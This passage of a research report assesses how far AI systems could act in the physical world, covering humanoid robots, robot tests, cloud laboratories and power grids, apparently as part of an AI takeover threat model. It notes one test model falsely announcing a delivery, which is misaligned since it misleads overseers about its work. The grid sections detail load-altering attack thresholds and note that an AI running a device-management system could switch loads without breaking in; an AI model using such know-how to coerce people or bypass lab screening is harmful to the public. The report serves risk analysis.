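Shipment totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. Some AgiBot robots have a human-like upper body on wheels, and Unitree has complained for months about counting these alongside legged robots, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, about 3,000 fewer than Counterpoint.

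The two firms seem to disagree much more about what the robots are for, but they may be describing much the same market. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year: 33.6% for entertainment, 27% for research and producing training data, 19% for guiding people in public places, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the founder of Smart Analytics Global as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. She may be counting robots rented out to dance at trade fairs as commercial. If so, the figures roughly agree, because all of Counterpoint's categories except research and data add up to 70.3%.

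Counterpoint's shares imply that about 3,900 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months, or roughly one for every 80 conventional industrial robots that factories were installing. The humanoids probably do less work than this number suggests. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, told IT之家 that manufacturing and logistics deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage. He expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

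Some humanoids have ordinary jobs. AgiBot's wheeled G2 loads and unloads machines at an electronics manufacturer and a car parts supplier. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. IT之家 describes shops as a demanding place to start, because goods change quickly and robots have to work around the clock. It says these conditions expose reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. The largest deployments still tend to be for show, such as the roughly 1,000 robots that AgiBot expects to have in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026.

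Orders are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that many of China's orders in 2025, worth over 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in total, came from state-owned companies. The Chinese government warned that year of a possible bubble, because commercial uses were lagging behind investment. However, the robots that companies bought for research may matter more than their current work suggests, because many record movements that will help train later robots.

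### Are the bodies or the control software to blame?

Cotra suspects that control software is the main reason humanoids aren't more useful, while Lee doubts their hands and durability. Teleoperation, or controlling a robot remotely, can help test whether software or hardware is the obstacle. If a person can do a job this way, the robot's body is good enough and its software is the obstacle. Better AI probably won't be enough for jobs that a skilled operator can't do through the robot.

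A reader of Inference Magazine's article on robots objected to its emphasis on hardware, arguing that people can learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, so an AI at least as capable as a person should too. The reader remembered a video, perhaps more than ten years old, of a teleoperated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house. A half-remembered video is weak evidence, since it may have left out failed attempts, but seeing what people can do by teleoperation is a good way to test whether the hardware is adequate.

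The roboticist Benjie Holson points out that a robot trained on human demonstrations can do no better than the person operating it. He adds that operators usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and find it hard to do much more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to start a nut on a bolt.

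*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a robot's control software has two parts. A language model plans what to do, and a second model turns each step into joint movements. The company Figure uses a planner with about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. The paper concludes that the movement model is what limits current demonstrations, such as unloading a dishwasher. If this is right, a more intelligent language model would not by itself make a robot good at handling objects, though it might plan longer jobs.

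### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong training data. He accepts that learning from enormous amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language models, but says that in each case engineers had first worked out how to present the data. Speech systems cut sound into short slices and separate its frequencies, using methods from the telephone industry. Image systems keep track of which pixels are next to each other. Language models break text into common words and fragments of words.

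Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording touch. They can record a voice and play it back elsewhere, but they can't do the same with the feeling of a screw beginning to slip. When Brooks wrote the essay in 2025, Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots largely on videos of people working, which show where their fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

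One reply to Brooks, raised in Cotra and Lee's debate, is that other sensors, such as infrared, might make up for some of the missing touch. The experiment also gives optimists some support, because the woman did eventually light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job might still be worth having if it worked all night. But she had spent her whole life learning to use hands that could feel, an experience that a robot trained on videos lacks.

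Brooks objects mainly to training on video alone. He praises a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the forces on its joints. He still expects any profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He bases this forecast on his own rule about how slowly laboratory demonstrations become products, so it is less well supported than his argument about data. He also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

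Galbot's pharmacies may be an early test of Brooks's forecast, depending on whether they make money and how much dexterity it takes to pick up a box of pills. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within 15 years, but thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids.

### Hands, batteries and repairs

Most working robots grip objects with suction cups or two parallel jaws instead of humanlike fingers. The parallel-jaw gripper dates from the 1960s, and the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

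Robot hands are also weaker and less sensitive than human ones, according to figures in Inference Magazine's article. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry nine and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertised as the world's most advanced, only four. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand in the article has 17 touch sensors and one from Unitree has 94. These gaps are very large, though a robot may not need thousands of sensors for most jobs.

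Newer hands are probably better. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink says it has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands and that its latest is the first in the industry with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. Full coverage doesn't show how finely the hand can feel or whether its fingers would last through a year of tightening bolts.

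Battery life is a more manageable problem. Suppose a robot works for two hours, near the top of the range Lee suggests, and then charges for one hour. With three such robots, two could be working at any time. Short battery life therefore raises the number of robots an AI would need by about half, as long as the robots can plug themselves in.

Frequent repairs would be harder to work around, since every breakdown creates another job that requires manual skill. Manufacturers announce their shipments much more readily than their failure rates, so it is hard to tell how long a humanoid runs before it needs repair. A source in Fortune's article calls humanoids "fragile in operation". AgiBot's introduction of liquid-cooled joints suggests that overheating is still a problem for motors under heavy load. An industrial arm is under less strain because it stays in one place and makes only the movements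 its engineers planned.

AI could speed up the search for better hardware. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to develop electronic skin, artificial muscles and clutches that would let one gearbox drive several joints. An AI might suggest promising materials and arrangements of sensors. Someone would still have to build them and test them through a month of heavy use, unless simulations became good enough to replace that test. Whether they can is probably the main uncertainty in any forecast that relies on AI to improve robot hardware quickly.

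### Tests of AI models running robots

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a robot may do a task well in a demonstration but unreliably in real use. Controlled tests are more informative than demonstrations because their results include failures as well as successes. In several such tests, general-purpose AI models controlled simple robots.

In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot. Each team had to drive the robot with its own controller, connect a laptop to its sensors, write software to steer it and finally program it to fetch a beach ball by itself. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team finished seven of the eight tasks, while the other finished six after the organisers gave it a hint. On the tasks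 that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

A test of two small teams on a single day can't show precisely how much Claude helped. Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that first experiment, failed when Anthropic tried it without human teammates, because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In a more striking follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) gave most of the same tasks to the newer Opus 4.7 and ran the test three times. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening instructions and approved the model's commands.

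On the four tasks that both human teams completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Robotics engineers would have been much faster than these volunteers, so the comparison exaggerates the model's lead over human experts. But within a year Anthropic's models went from failing to connect to the robot to connecting in minutes, and Anthropic says it made no special effort to improve their robotics skills.

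Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it back towards the start, but couldn't control where the ball went. People using the handheld controller had learned to control it, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did so automatically. The robot's body was therefore good enough, which supports Cotra's side of the dispute for this task. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could succeed with more time and supporting software. *Project Pilot* describes similar tests with a drone, which Anthropic has since worked on with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real settings.

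Andon Labs had earlier tested models on household errands. In Butter-Bench, language models controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera but no arms, so the test measured planning, not dexterity. The robot had to find some packages, work out which contained butter, take the butter to a person and wait for them to pick it up. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average success rate of 40%. Three people controlling the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95%.

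Some of the failures had little to do with robotics. In one task, the robot was supposed to notice that the person who wanted the butter had moved and ask where they were. Every model failed all five times. In another, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Other failures were more physical. One robot fell down some stairs after driving closer to photograph them as a warning.

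Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training in reasoning about physical space, scored only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not help much with practical intelligence. Each task was attempted five times, so one lucky run changes that task's score by 20 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between models and people is too large to dismiss. All the models date from 2025, however, and newer ones may do better, given the improvement in Project Fetch.

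Tests of robot arms also show rapid progress, at least in simulation. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboLab-120, a benchmark in which simulated robots handle objects. On NVIDIA's leaderboard, the top system succeeded in 86% of 3,000 attempts and the runner-up in 57%. Both use a language model as an agent, and both outperformed the listed models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. This is some evidence against the view that better language models would help mainly with planning.

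The top system moved its gripper at an average of about eight centimetres per second, so reaching half a metre would take about six seconds. That might be acceptable for an AI with many robots, but a success rate of 86% is a bigger problem in a long job. If a repair needed ten such actions and the robot couldn't recover from a mistake, it would finish only about 22% of the time, compared with about 90% if each action succeeded 99% of the time. Real robots also have to cope with dirt, worn parts and slippery surfaces that a simulation may leave out.

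### Replacing a failed cooling pump

A repair in a data centre shows how these abilities are used together. Suppose a pump that circulates chilled water to cool the servers fails. Large data centres usually have standby pumps, so the servers can keep running, but somebody has to replace the failed pump, which may weigh hundreds of kilograms, before too many others break. The table shows which steps machines now commonly do outside demonstrations.

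| Step | Do machines do it now? | What people usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the failure and start a standby pump | Yes | Check the alarm |
| Find the fault | Partly: software compares vibration, temperature and flow with normal readings | Inspect the pump and take measurements |
| Order a replacement | Mostly, if the stock system lists the right model | Approve the purchase or find a substitute |
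| Deliver it | Partly: robots move goods in some warehouses, and driverless lorries serve a few routes | Load the pump, drive most lorries and unload at the other end |
| Cut off the power and water | Partly: software stops the motor and closes any motorised valves | Lock the breaker, close other valves by hand and drain the pipe |
| Remove the old pump | No | Disconnect the wires, undo the bolts and lift it out with a hoist |
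| Fit the new pump | No | Line it up, seal the joints, tighten the bolts and connect the wires |
| Refill and test | Partly: software runs the pump and reads the sensors | Let out trapped air and look for leaks |

The two steps that machines don't do are the ones that need hands. Pump and motor shafts often have to line up to within a fraction of a millimetre, but Holson estimates that trained robots are precise only to one to three centimetres. Loosening a stuck bolt may take a lot of force at an awkward angle behind a pipe. A mistake could also be worse than leaving the job undone, since a badly sealed joint might flood the room and stop the working pumps too.

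A model that can work out how to connect to an unfamiliar robot could probably also read a pump manual and direct an untrained worker through an earpiece, but it would still need that worker on site to do the physical work.

Data centre owners could make the job easier for machines by redesigning the equipment. For example, they could mount each pump on rails with self-sealing connectors, so a specialised cart could swap it. But existing data centres have thousands of other parts designed for people to replace, and people would have to do the conversion. Some of the Chinese humanoid orders that Fortune mentions were for data centres, but a robot that can't change a pump can still be useful there for inspecting equipment or showing visitors round.

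An AI could also put off the problem with spare equipment. Suppose a data centre has ten pumps and needs eight, and each pump fails about once every ten years. Without repairs, it would run short of pumps after three to four years on average. Doubling the standby pumps from two to four would add roughly two years. But power supplies, fans, valves and filters would also be wearing out, and any of them might stop the servers long before the spare pumps ran out.

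## How much laboratory work runs without people

Robots are better suited to a biology laboratory than to a data centre's pump room. Much of the work in molecular biology consists of moving tiny amounts of liquid between containers, as The Guardian noted in a 2022 feature, and many of the containers come in standard sizes. Cloud laboratories take advantage of this by using instruments to carry out experiments that customers, or AIs working for them, submit remotely as software instructions.

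### From order to result

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how an order usually proceeds. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment, then specifies the experiment in the laboratory's software. The customer can send in samples or use the laboratory's own materials. While the instruments run the experiment, the customer can usually follow the data and often change the instructions. At the end the customer downloads a report, and the laboratory sometimes ships the physical products.

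Software has taken over some of the early steps. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a Boston biotechnology company, opened its cloud laboratory to customers in March 2026. Customers can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI program immediately reports whether the machines can run it and what it would cost. Other software coordinates the instruments. Each instrument sits on a cart with a robot arm, and a magnetic track carries plates of samples between carts.

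Getting a price is much easier than getting an experiment to run. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same month, says that a new customer has to check that the procedure suits the instruments, write it for the provider's own software and then refine the automation, with help from the provider's staff. The staff therefore learn a good deal about a customer's plans before the first run, and the effort is mainly worthwhile for customers who want to repeat a procedure many times. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the oldest providers, reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

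People also handle the materials. Carnegie Mellon University says "robots and technicians" run the experiments on more than 130 pieces of equipment at its cloud laboratory, which uses Emerald's system. Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time* describes Emerald's staff carrying out customers' instructions in a highly automated building. Staff unpack samples, load chemicals and plastic plates, and deal with machines that jam.

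Brockmann and colleagues add that someone at the bench can check quality more often and catch mistakes earlier than someone following the experiment online. Some tasks still have no suitable robot. Customers also need laboratory experience to choose a sensible experiment and foresee how it might fail, though this is the part of the job an AI is most likely to take over.

### Openings, closures and owners

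The writer Rob Reid said on a podcast that there were dozens of cloud laboratories, maybe a hundred. RAND's *Documenting Cloud Labs*, published in April 2025, surveyed 15 organisations worldwide. According to the forum post, most of those 15 seem to be internal facilities that outsiders can't use, and only a handful of cloud laboratories sell their services to outside scientists, the main ones being Emerald, Ginkgo and Strateos. The smallest count is the most relevant to an AI looking for a laboratory to hire, but an AI that already ran a drug company's research might use an internal one.

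Emerald cut 30 jobs and closed its San Francisco offices because it could not find suitable buildings there, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices*. Its new laboratory in Austin, Texas, is seven times larger than the old one. In 2024, Fast Company's *This cloud-based lab uses AI and robotics* reported that the laboratory had about 230 machines and could run up to 500 experiments at once.

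Strateos once offered remote access to more than 200 instruments in California, but Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) reported that the company was turning to laboratories on clients' sites. According to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*, the drug company Eli Lilly launched a remote-controlled laboratory in San Diego with Strateos and four years later sold most of it to Arctoris, a research contractor that moved the equipment to Oxford. The forum post still lists two Strateos laboratories in California, which may be out of date.

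Ginkgo is expanding fastest, but it is losing money. In November 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said that its Boston laboratory had more than 100 carts and that it had sold an automated laboratory to the drug company Novo. Its revenue for the quarter was $28 million, slightly less than a year earlier, and it lost $41 million. It had $285 million in cash and expected to use $125 million to $150 million over the year, so it had enough for about two years at that rate.

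Government money may matter more than private customers. Ginkgo Bioworks puts the US National Science Foundation's programme for a network of cloud laboratories at about $400 million, and expects to supply carts and software for sites at Caltech, the University of Maryland and Northwestern University. Ginkgo is also giving laboratory time to X-Labs, a separate $1.5 billion programme. It describes X-Labs as a ten-year fund for independent research teams, so most of that money probably won't go to robots.

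The US Department of Energy is connecting research facilities it already owns. Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* describes a project to replace dozens of separate login systems with one shared by 17 national laboratories and 28 other facilities. One part of the project aims to cut the analysis of particle accelerator data from months to almost no time, so that the accelerators work more like self-driving laboratories, which use the results of each experiment to choose the next. Faster analysis would let an AI direct more experiments, but people would still have to maintain the accelerators.

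### Experiments that AI models designed

AI models have been able to operate laboratory equipment for several years. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon built Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned chemistry experiments and sent commands to laboratory machines. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, in which several AI programs improved a method of making DNA until each step succeeded 97.7% of the time on average. At that rate, about 83% of strands as long as the eight-letter test strand would be complete, but fewer than 10% of hundred-letter strands would be.

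The largest of these experiments connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds over six months, in which the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project, including other runs, tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 measurements.

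The best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. But those figures come from small tubes that people handled. In the robots' own plates, the same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre. Another of GPT-5's mixtures did much better in the robots' plates, producing nearly three times as much protein as the previous record holder did in similar plates.

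It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also improved the cell extract and the DNA that encodes the protein just before that round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed clear production of only six.

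#### What the staff did

People did more than prepare, load and unload materials, though Smith and colleagues say human intervention was mostly limited to those tasks. According to their paper, Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the programs that the machines used to run the experiments. When the robots dispensed some ingredients unreliably, staff tested new versions by hand and changed the recipes. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and an outside company grew the DNA in bulk. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant, which seems fair, since GPT-5 mainly replaced the scientists who would have chosen the mixtures, and people still kept the robots working.

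Each experiment may still have needed little labour. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. A few people can apparently support thousands of tests, as long as the tests are nearly identical.

The project also shows what automatic checks can miss. The researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because a program rejected any that broke its rules or that the machines couldn't carry out. Two faulty plates still got through. In one, a unit conversion error meant GPT-5's recipe supplied only sugars, and the robots ran it anyway. An experienced technician would probably have noticed. Two mistakes in 480 plates is a very good record, but the program checked whether an order was valid and feasible, not whether it was sensible or safe.

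Faster AI would speed up only part of this work. The reactions generally took 20 hours, regardless of GPT-5's speed. But the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so most of the time was probably spent preparing materials, waiting for instruments and deciding what to do next. Better automation could shorten all three steps.

### The concern about experiments without a human experimenter

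A cloud laboratory could do some of the work that Yudkowsky and Soares assign to laboratory assistants in their argument, and its staff would not have to know that their customer was an AI. It might also reduce the human help an AI would need in RAND's pathogen scenario.

Brockmann and colleagues conclude that a cloud laboratory could let human weapon-makers use fewer trained people and attract less attention. But they think it would help only with development and testing. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce a chemical or biological weapon on a military scale in a cloud laboratory without being noticed. The makers would also still need materials, practical know-how and a way to spread the weapon.

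The forum post describes cloud laboratories as a small risk at present and contract research organisations, companies whose human staff run experiments for clients, as a greater concern. For many specialised procedures, a skilled person is more useful than a robot designed for repetition. An AI might also hire such a contractor, so cloud laboratories add less to its access to laboratory work than they first seem to. They could still speed up experiments, allow more of them, and reduce the number of people who see each one.

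#### Customer checks, order screening and staff

The forum post recommends that laboratories verify customers' identities, check that they have a legitimate purpose, and screen both the genetic material in an order and the planned procedure for signs of danger. It also recommends common standards and laws so that a customer whom one provider rejects can't just go to another. It compares these measures with the checks that synthetic DNA companies use, and notes that a US framework for screening DNA orders, from the Biden administration, already defines cloud laboratories.

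Export controls add another check when the customer and the laboratory are in different countries. The 43 participants in the Australia Group coordinate controls on materials and equipment relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and the group lists items that need a licence. Its rules can apply to samples going to a laboratory, products coming back and some technical data. Brockmann and colleagues warn that new biotechnology companies often know much less about these rules than established ones, and recommend that governments contact the new companies directly.

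Customer checks are better at stopping impostors than at restraining an AI that a genuine customer has put in charge of its research. GPT-5, for example, had access to Ginkgo's laboratory because OpenAI and Ginkgo granted it. Order screening and questions from staff would still apply to such an AI. OpenAI says the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its own safety rules. As companies buy their own automated laboratories, more of the responsibility for screening their AI's orders will fall on them.

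Staff are a useful safeguard partly because they have to work beside the machines. According to the forum post, a laboratory's engineers have good reason to want to know if a customer is making something that could infect them. They also have to understand a new procedure to get it running, so they are likely to question a strange request. This protection could weaken if software takes over the conversations with customers. Ginkgo's instant assessments are a small step in that direction, but people still have to set up new procedures.

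### What an AI could do with a laboratory

An AI that controlled a cloud laboratory would gain very little direct force. The robot arms move small plates between instruments inside one building, and staff can switch them off. The AI could ruin experiments or delay drug research, but this would be much less disruptive than blocking a city's roads. It could coerce people only with something it had made there, and the quantities are small. Each reaction was 20 microlitres, less than an ordinary drop of water, so even if every well on all 580 plates had held one, the project would have used less than five litres.

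The more important product of a laboratory is knowledge. An AI could use one to test ideas about medicines, materials or the small self-copying machines that Cotra considers a possible route to self-sufficiency, and the experiments would reveal errors that reasoning alone might miss. But today's cloud laboratories mostly run established procedures on standard equipment. An AI developing a very new technology would probably need instruments that don't exist yet, and people would have to build and install them, at least at first.

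A cloud laboratory can't keep itself running. It uses up plates, chemicals and biological materials from many suppliers, and its instruments need calibration and repair. Ginkgo's carts can pass plates to one another, but if deliveries stopped, the laboratory could run the experiments GPT-5 designs only until its supplies ran out.

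## Disrupting the power grid and keeping it running

A laboratory can use its stock of plates and chemicals for a while, but its instruments stop as soon as the electricity does. Robot factories, water pumps and any data centre without backup power would stop too. An AI that wanted to cause disruption would therefore have good reason to attack the grid, but wanting to keep running would be a good reason not to.

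### How a grid stays in balance

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. Operators forecast demand from the weather and past use, then schedule enough generators to meet it. Small errors in the forecast change the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It is normally 60 in North America and 50 in most other places. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the large spinning generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand, because they speed up.

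*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes what happens after a sudden imbalance between supply and demand. At first, the momentum of the spinning machines slows the change in frequency. Within seconds, automatic controllers raise or lower the generators' output, and over the next few minutes the operator brings in extra generators to restore the normal frequency. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic equipment is meant to prevent this by cutting off blocks of customers first, which is called load shedding.

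A grid can also fail even when total supply matches total demand. Operators can't choose which lines the electricity takes, so one line may carry too much. Protective equipment then disconnects that line, its power moves to other lines, and those may overload too. Operators normally plan for the loss of any one generator, line or transformer, but the grid may not withstand losing several at once.

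### Which parts software controls

Utilities run the grid with operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Software adjusts the output of generators and opens and closes breakers in substations. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, says that the substations connecting Polish wind and solar farms to the grid typically have no staff on site and that operators manage them remotely. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) includes frequency control and load shedding among the grid's emergency measures that rely on communication.

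Newer equipment depends even more on software. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Manufacturers can often monitor and update them over the internet. Utilities and other companies also switch groups of car chargers, heaters and air conditioners on and off to match supply.

The amounts of power involved are large. California had more than 15 gigawatts (GW) of batteries in 2025. One industry estimate that year put North America's virtual power plants (groups of small devices that a company manages together) at about 37 GW. European solar manufacturers estimated that inverters made in China handled over 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity, though these manufacturers compete with Chinese ones. A single company could switch much less power with one command than any of these totals.

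Manufacturers may also know more about small devices than grid operators do. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop solar systems in 2025. Investigators relied partly on data from two inverter manufacturers to learn how those systems had behaved.

### Half a million heaters

Switching on 500,000 two-kilowatt electric heaters at once would add 1 GW of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The grid's frequency would start to fall much as it would if a reactor of that size had stopped.

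On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator held about 1 GW of automatic backup, enough to cover the loss of the grid's largest generator. The heaters would have used up nearly all of it. That afternoon, lightning struck a power line, and a gas power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators stopped, removing almost 1.9 GW of supply. It would take some 950,000 heaters to cause an imbalance that large. Load shedding cut off about a million customers, but the rest of the grid kept working and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

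Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, simulated sudden increases in demand on a model of Britain's grid with about 40 GW of total demand. Without batteries, load shedding began after an increase of 1,027 megawatts (MW), equivalent to switching on about 514,000 heaters. With 500 MW of batteries, load shedding began at 1,541 MW, or about 771,000 heaters. In the faster of two battery settings, the 1,027 MW increase pushed the grid's frequency only slightly below its normal range.

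In the model, once load shedding began, disconnecting 5% of demand was enough to stabilise the frequency and prevent a nationwide blackout. The model is simplified, and the real thresholds depend on how many generators are spinning and how much backup the operator has bought that day.

An attacker would probably need access to more devices than these figures suggest, because a heater that is already on can't add to demand, and a charger without a car can't either. The devices would also have to switch on almost together, because the operator could start more power stations if the increase took half an hour. But a company that manages chargers already has permission to switch them, so an AI running its management system would not need to break into half a million homes. According to Maksud and Lakshminarayana, the British government plans cyber security rules for companies that control large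 loads.

### From a sudden load to a blackout

In 2018, Soltan and colleagues simulated how an attack of this kind might spread. In a small model of a grid in the western United States, a 30% increase in demand made every generator disconnect. The model was small enough that 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters could cause that increase.

Soltan and colleagues got a more alarming result from a much smaller increase in demand. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer 2008 peak, an increase of only 1% overloaded some lines and started a chain of failures that took out 263 lines and left 86% of demand unserved. They estimated that the increase would take about 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households.

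In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) simulated attacks on a large North American regional grid and included more of the protective equipment that real grids have. They found that an attack could split the grid or force load shedding, but that the protections could prevent a complete blackout. This suggests that the Polish simulation is a poor guide to what 210,000 air conditioners would usually do.

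In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah then questioned how far those protections would help against an attacker who knew the state of the grid and could choose where to change demand. Most criminals with a collection of hacked heaters wouldn't know the grid's state, but an AI that a utility used to schedule its generators would.

Operators can make such attacks harder by running the grid more cautiously. In later work on a standard model of the New England grid, Soltan and colleagues found generator settings that prevented line overloads even if an attacker changed demand by up to 8%. The settings raised operating costs by at most 2% with one method and at most 6% with another. Operators would have to pay this extra cost every day, whether or not an attack ever happened.

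### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

The best-known real attacks targeted utilities' own control systems rather than household devices. Soltan and colleagues report that the first Ukrainian attack cut off power to 225,000 people. CERT Polska described the attack in Poland in an initial report and in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which disclosed the attack on a second heat and power plant.

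| Attack | What stopped | Duration and recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity from three regional companies | Up to about six hours; staff drove to substations and closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | One large substation supplying part of the city | About an hour; staff switched the power back on by hand |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Communication between at least 30 sites and the grid's operators | No outage; the sites kept generating |
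| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A steam turbine and a water treatment system | A short outage at the plant; 50,000 residents kept their heating |

The Polish attackers damaged the controllers that let operators manage the wind and solar farms remotely. CERT Polska says their access also created a risk of interrupting generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A single large power station can produce more than many small ones together.

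On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a larger heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that analysts linked the attacks to a Russian hacking group. Suspicious activity at the larger plant had begun by March, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind it. An outsider can spend months gaining the access needed to send the few commands that an outage may take.

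These cases support Karnofsky's view that staff can usually undo a cyberattack on infrastructure within hours, though the attackers in Poland reached only a small part of the country's generation. Those attackers broke the controllers, so nobody, including them, could then use that equipment to command the sites. An AI that wanted to coerce a country would need to keep the controllers working.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

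The blackout of 28 April 2025 was far larger than any caused by these attacks, but Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that several weaknesses combined to cause it. The main problem was voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that pushes current through the lines.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France controlled two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The steps they took also raised the voltage in Spain, though it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar generation. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz. Another 928 MW disconnected within the next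 two seconds.

Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which made other generators disconnect too. The generators had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Small rooftop systems also switched off, probably because of the rising voltage. By 12:33:24, Spain and Portugal had lost their last connection to the rest of Europe.

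Power Magazine puts the early losses at just over 2.5 GW. According to Digital Substation, the two countries eventually lost 31.5 GW of demand. Load shedding started automatically but could not help, because it was designed for power shortages, not excessive voltage.

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 staff had connected about 58% of its capacity and had no time to connect the rest by hand. ENTSO-E's panel recommends automating the connection. Automation would make the grid safer in accidents that happen too fast for people to respond, but if it accepted remote commands, it would also give an attacker more equipment to misuse. An automatic switch that responds only to the local voltage would avoid much of that risk.

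### How staff restored the supply

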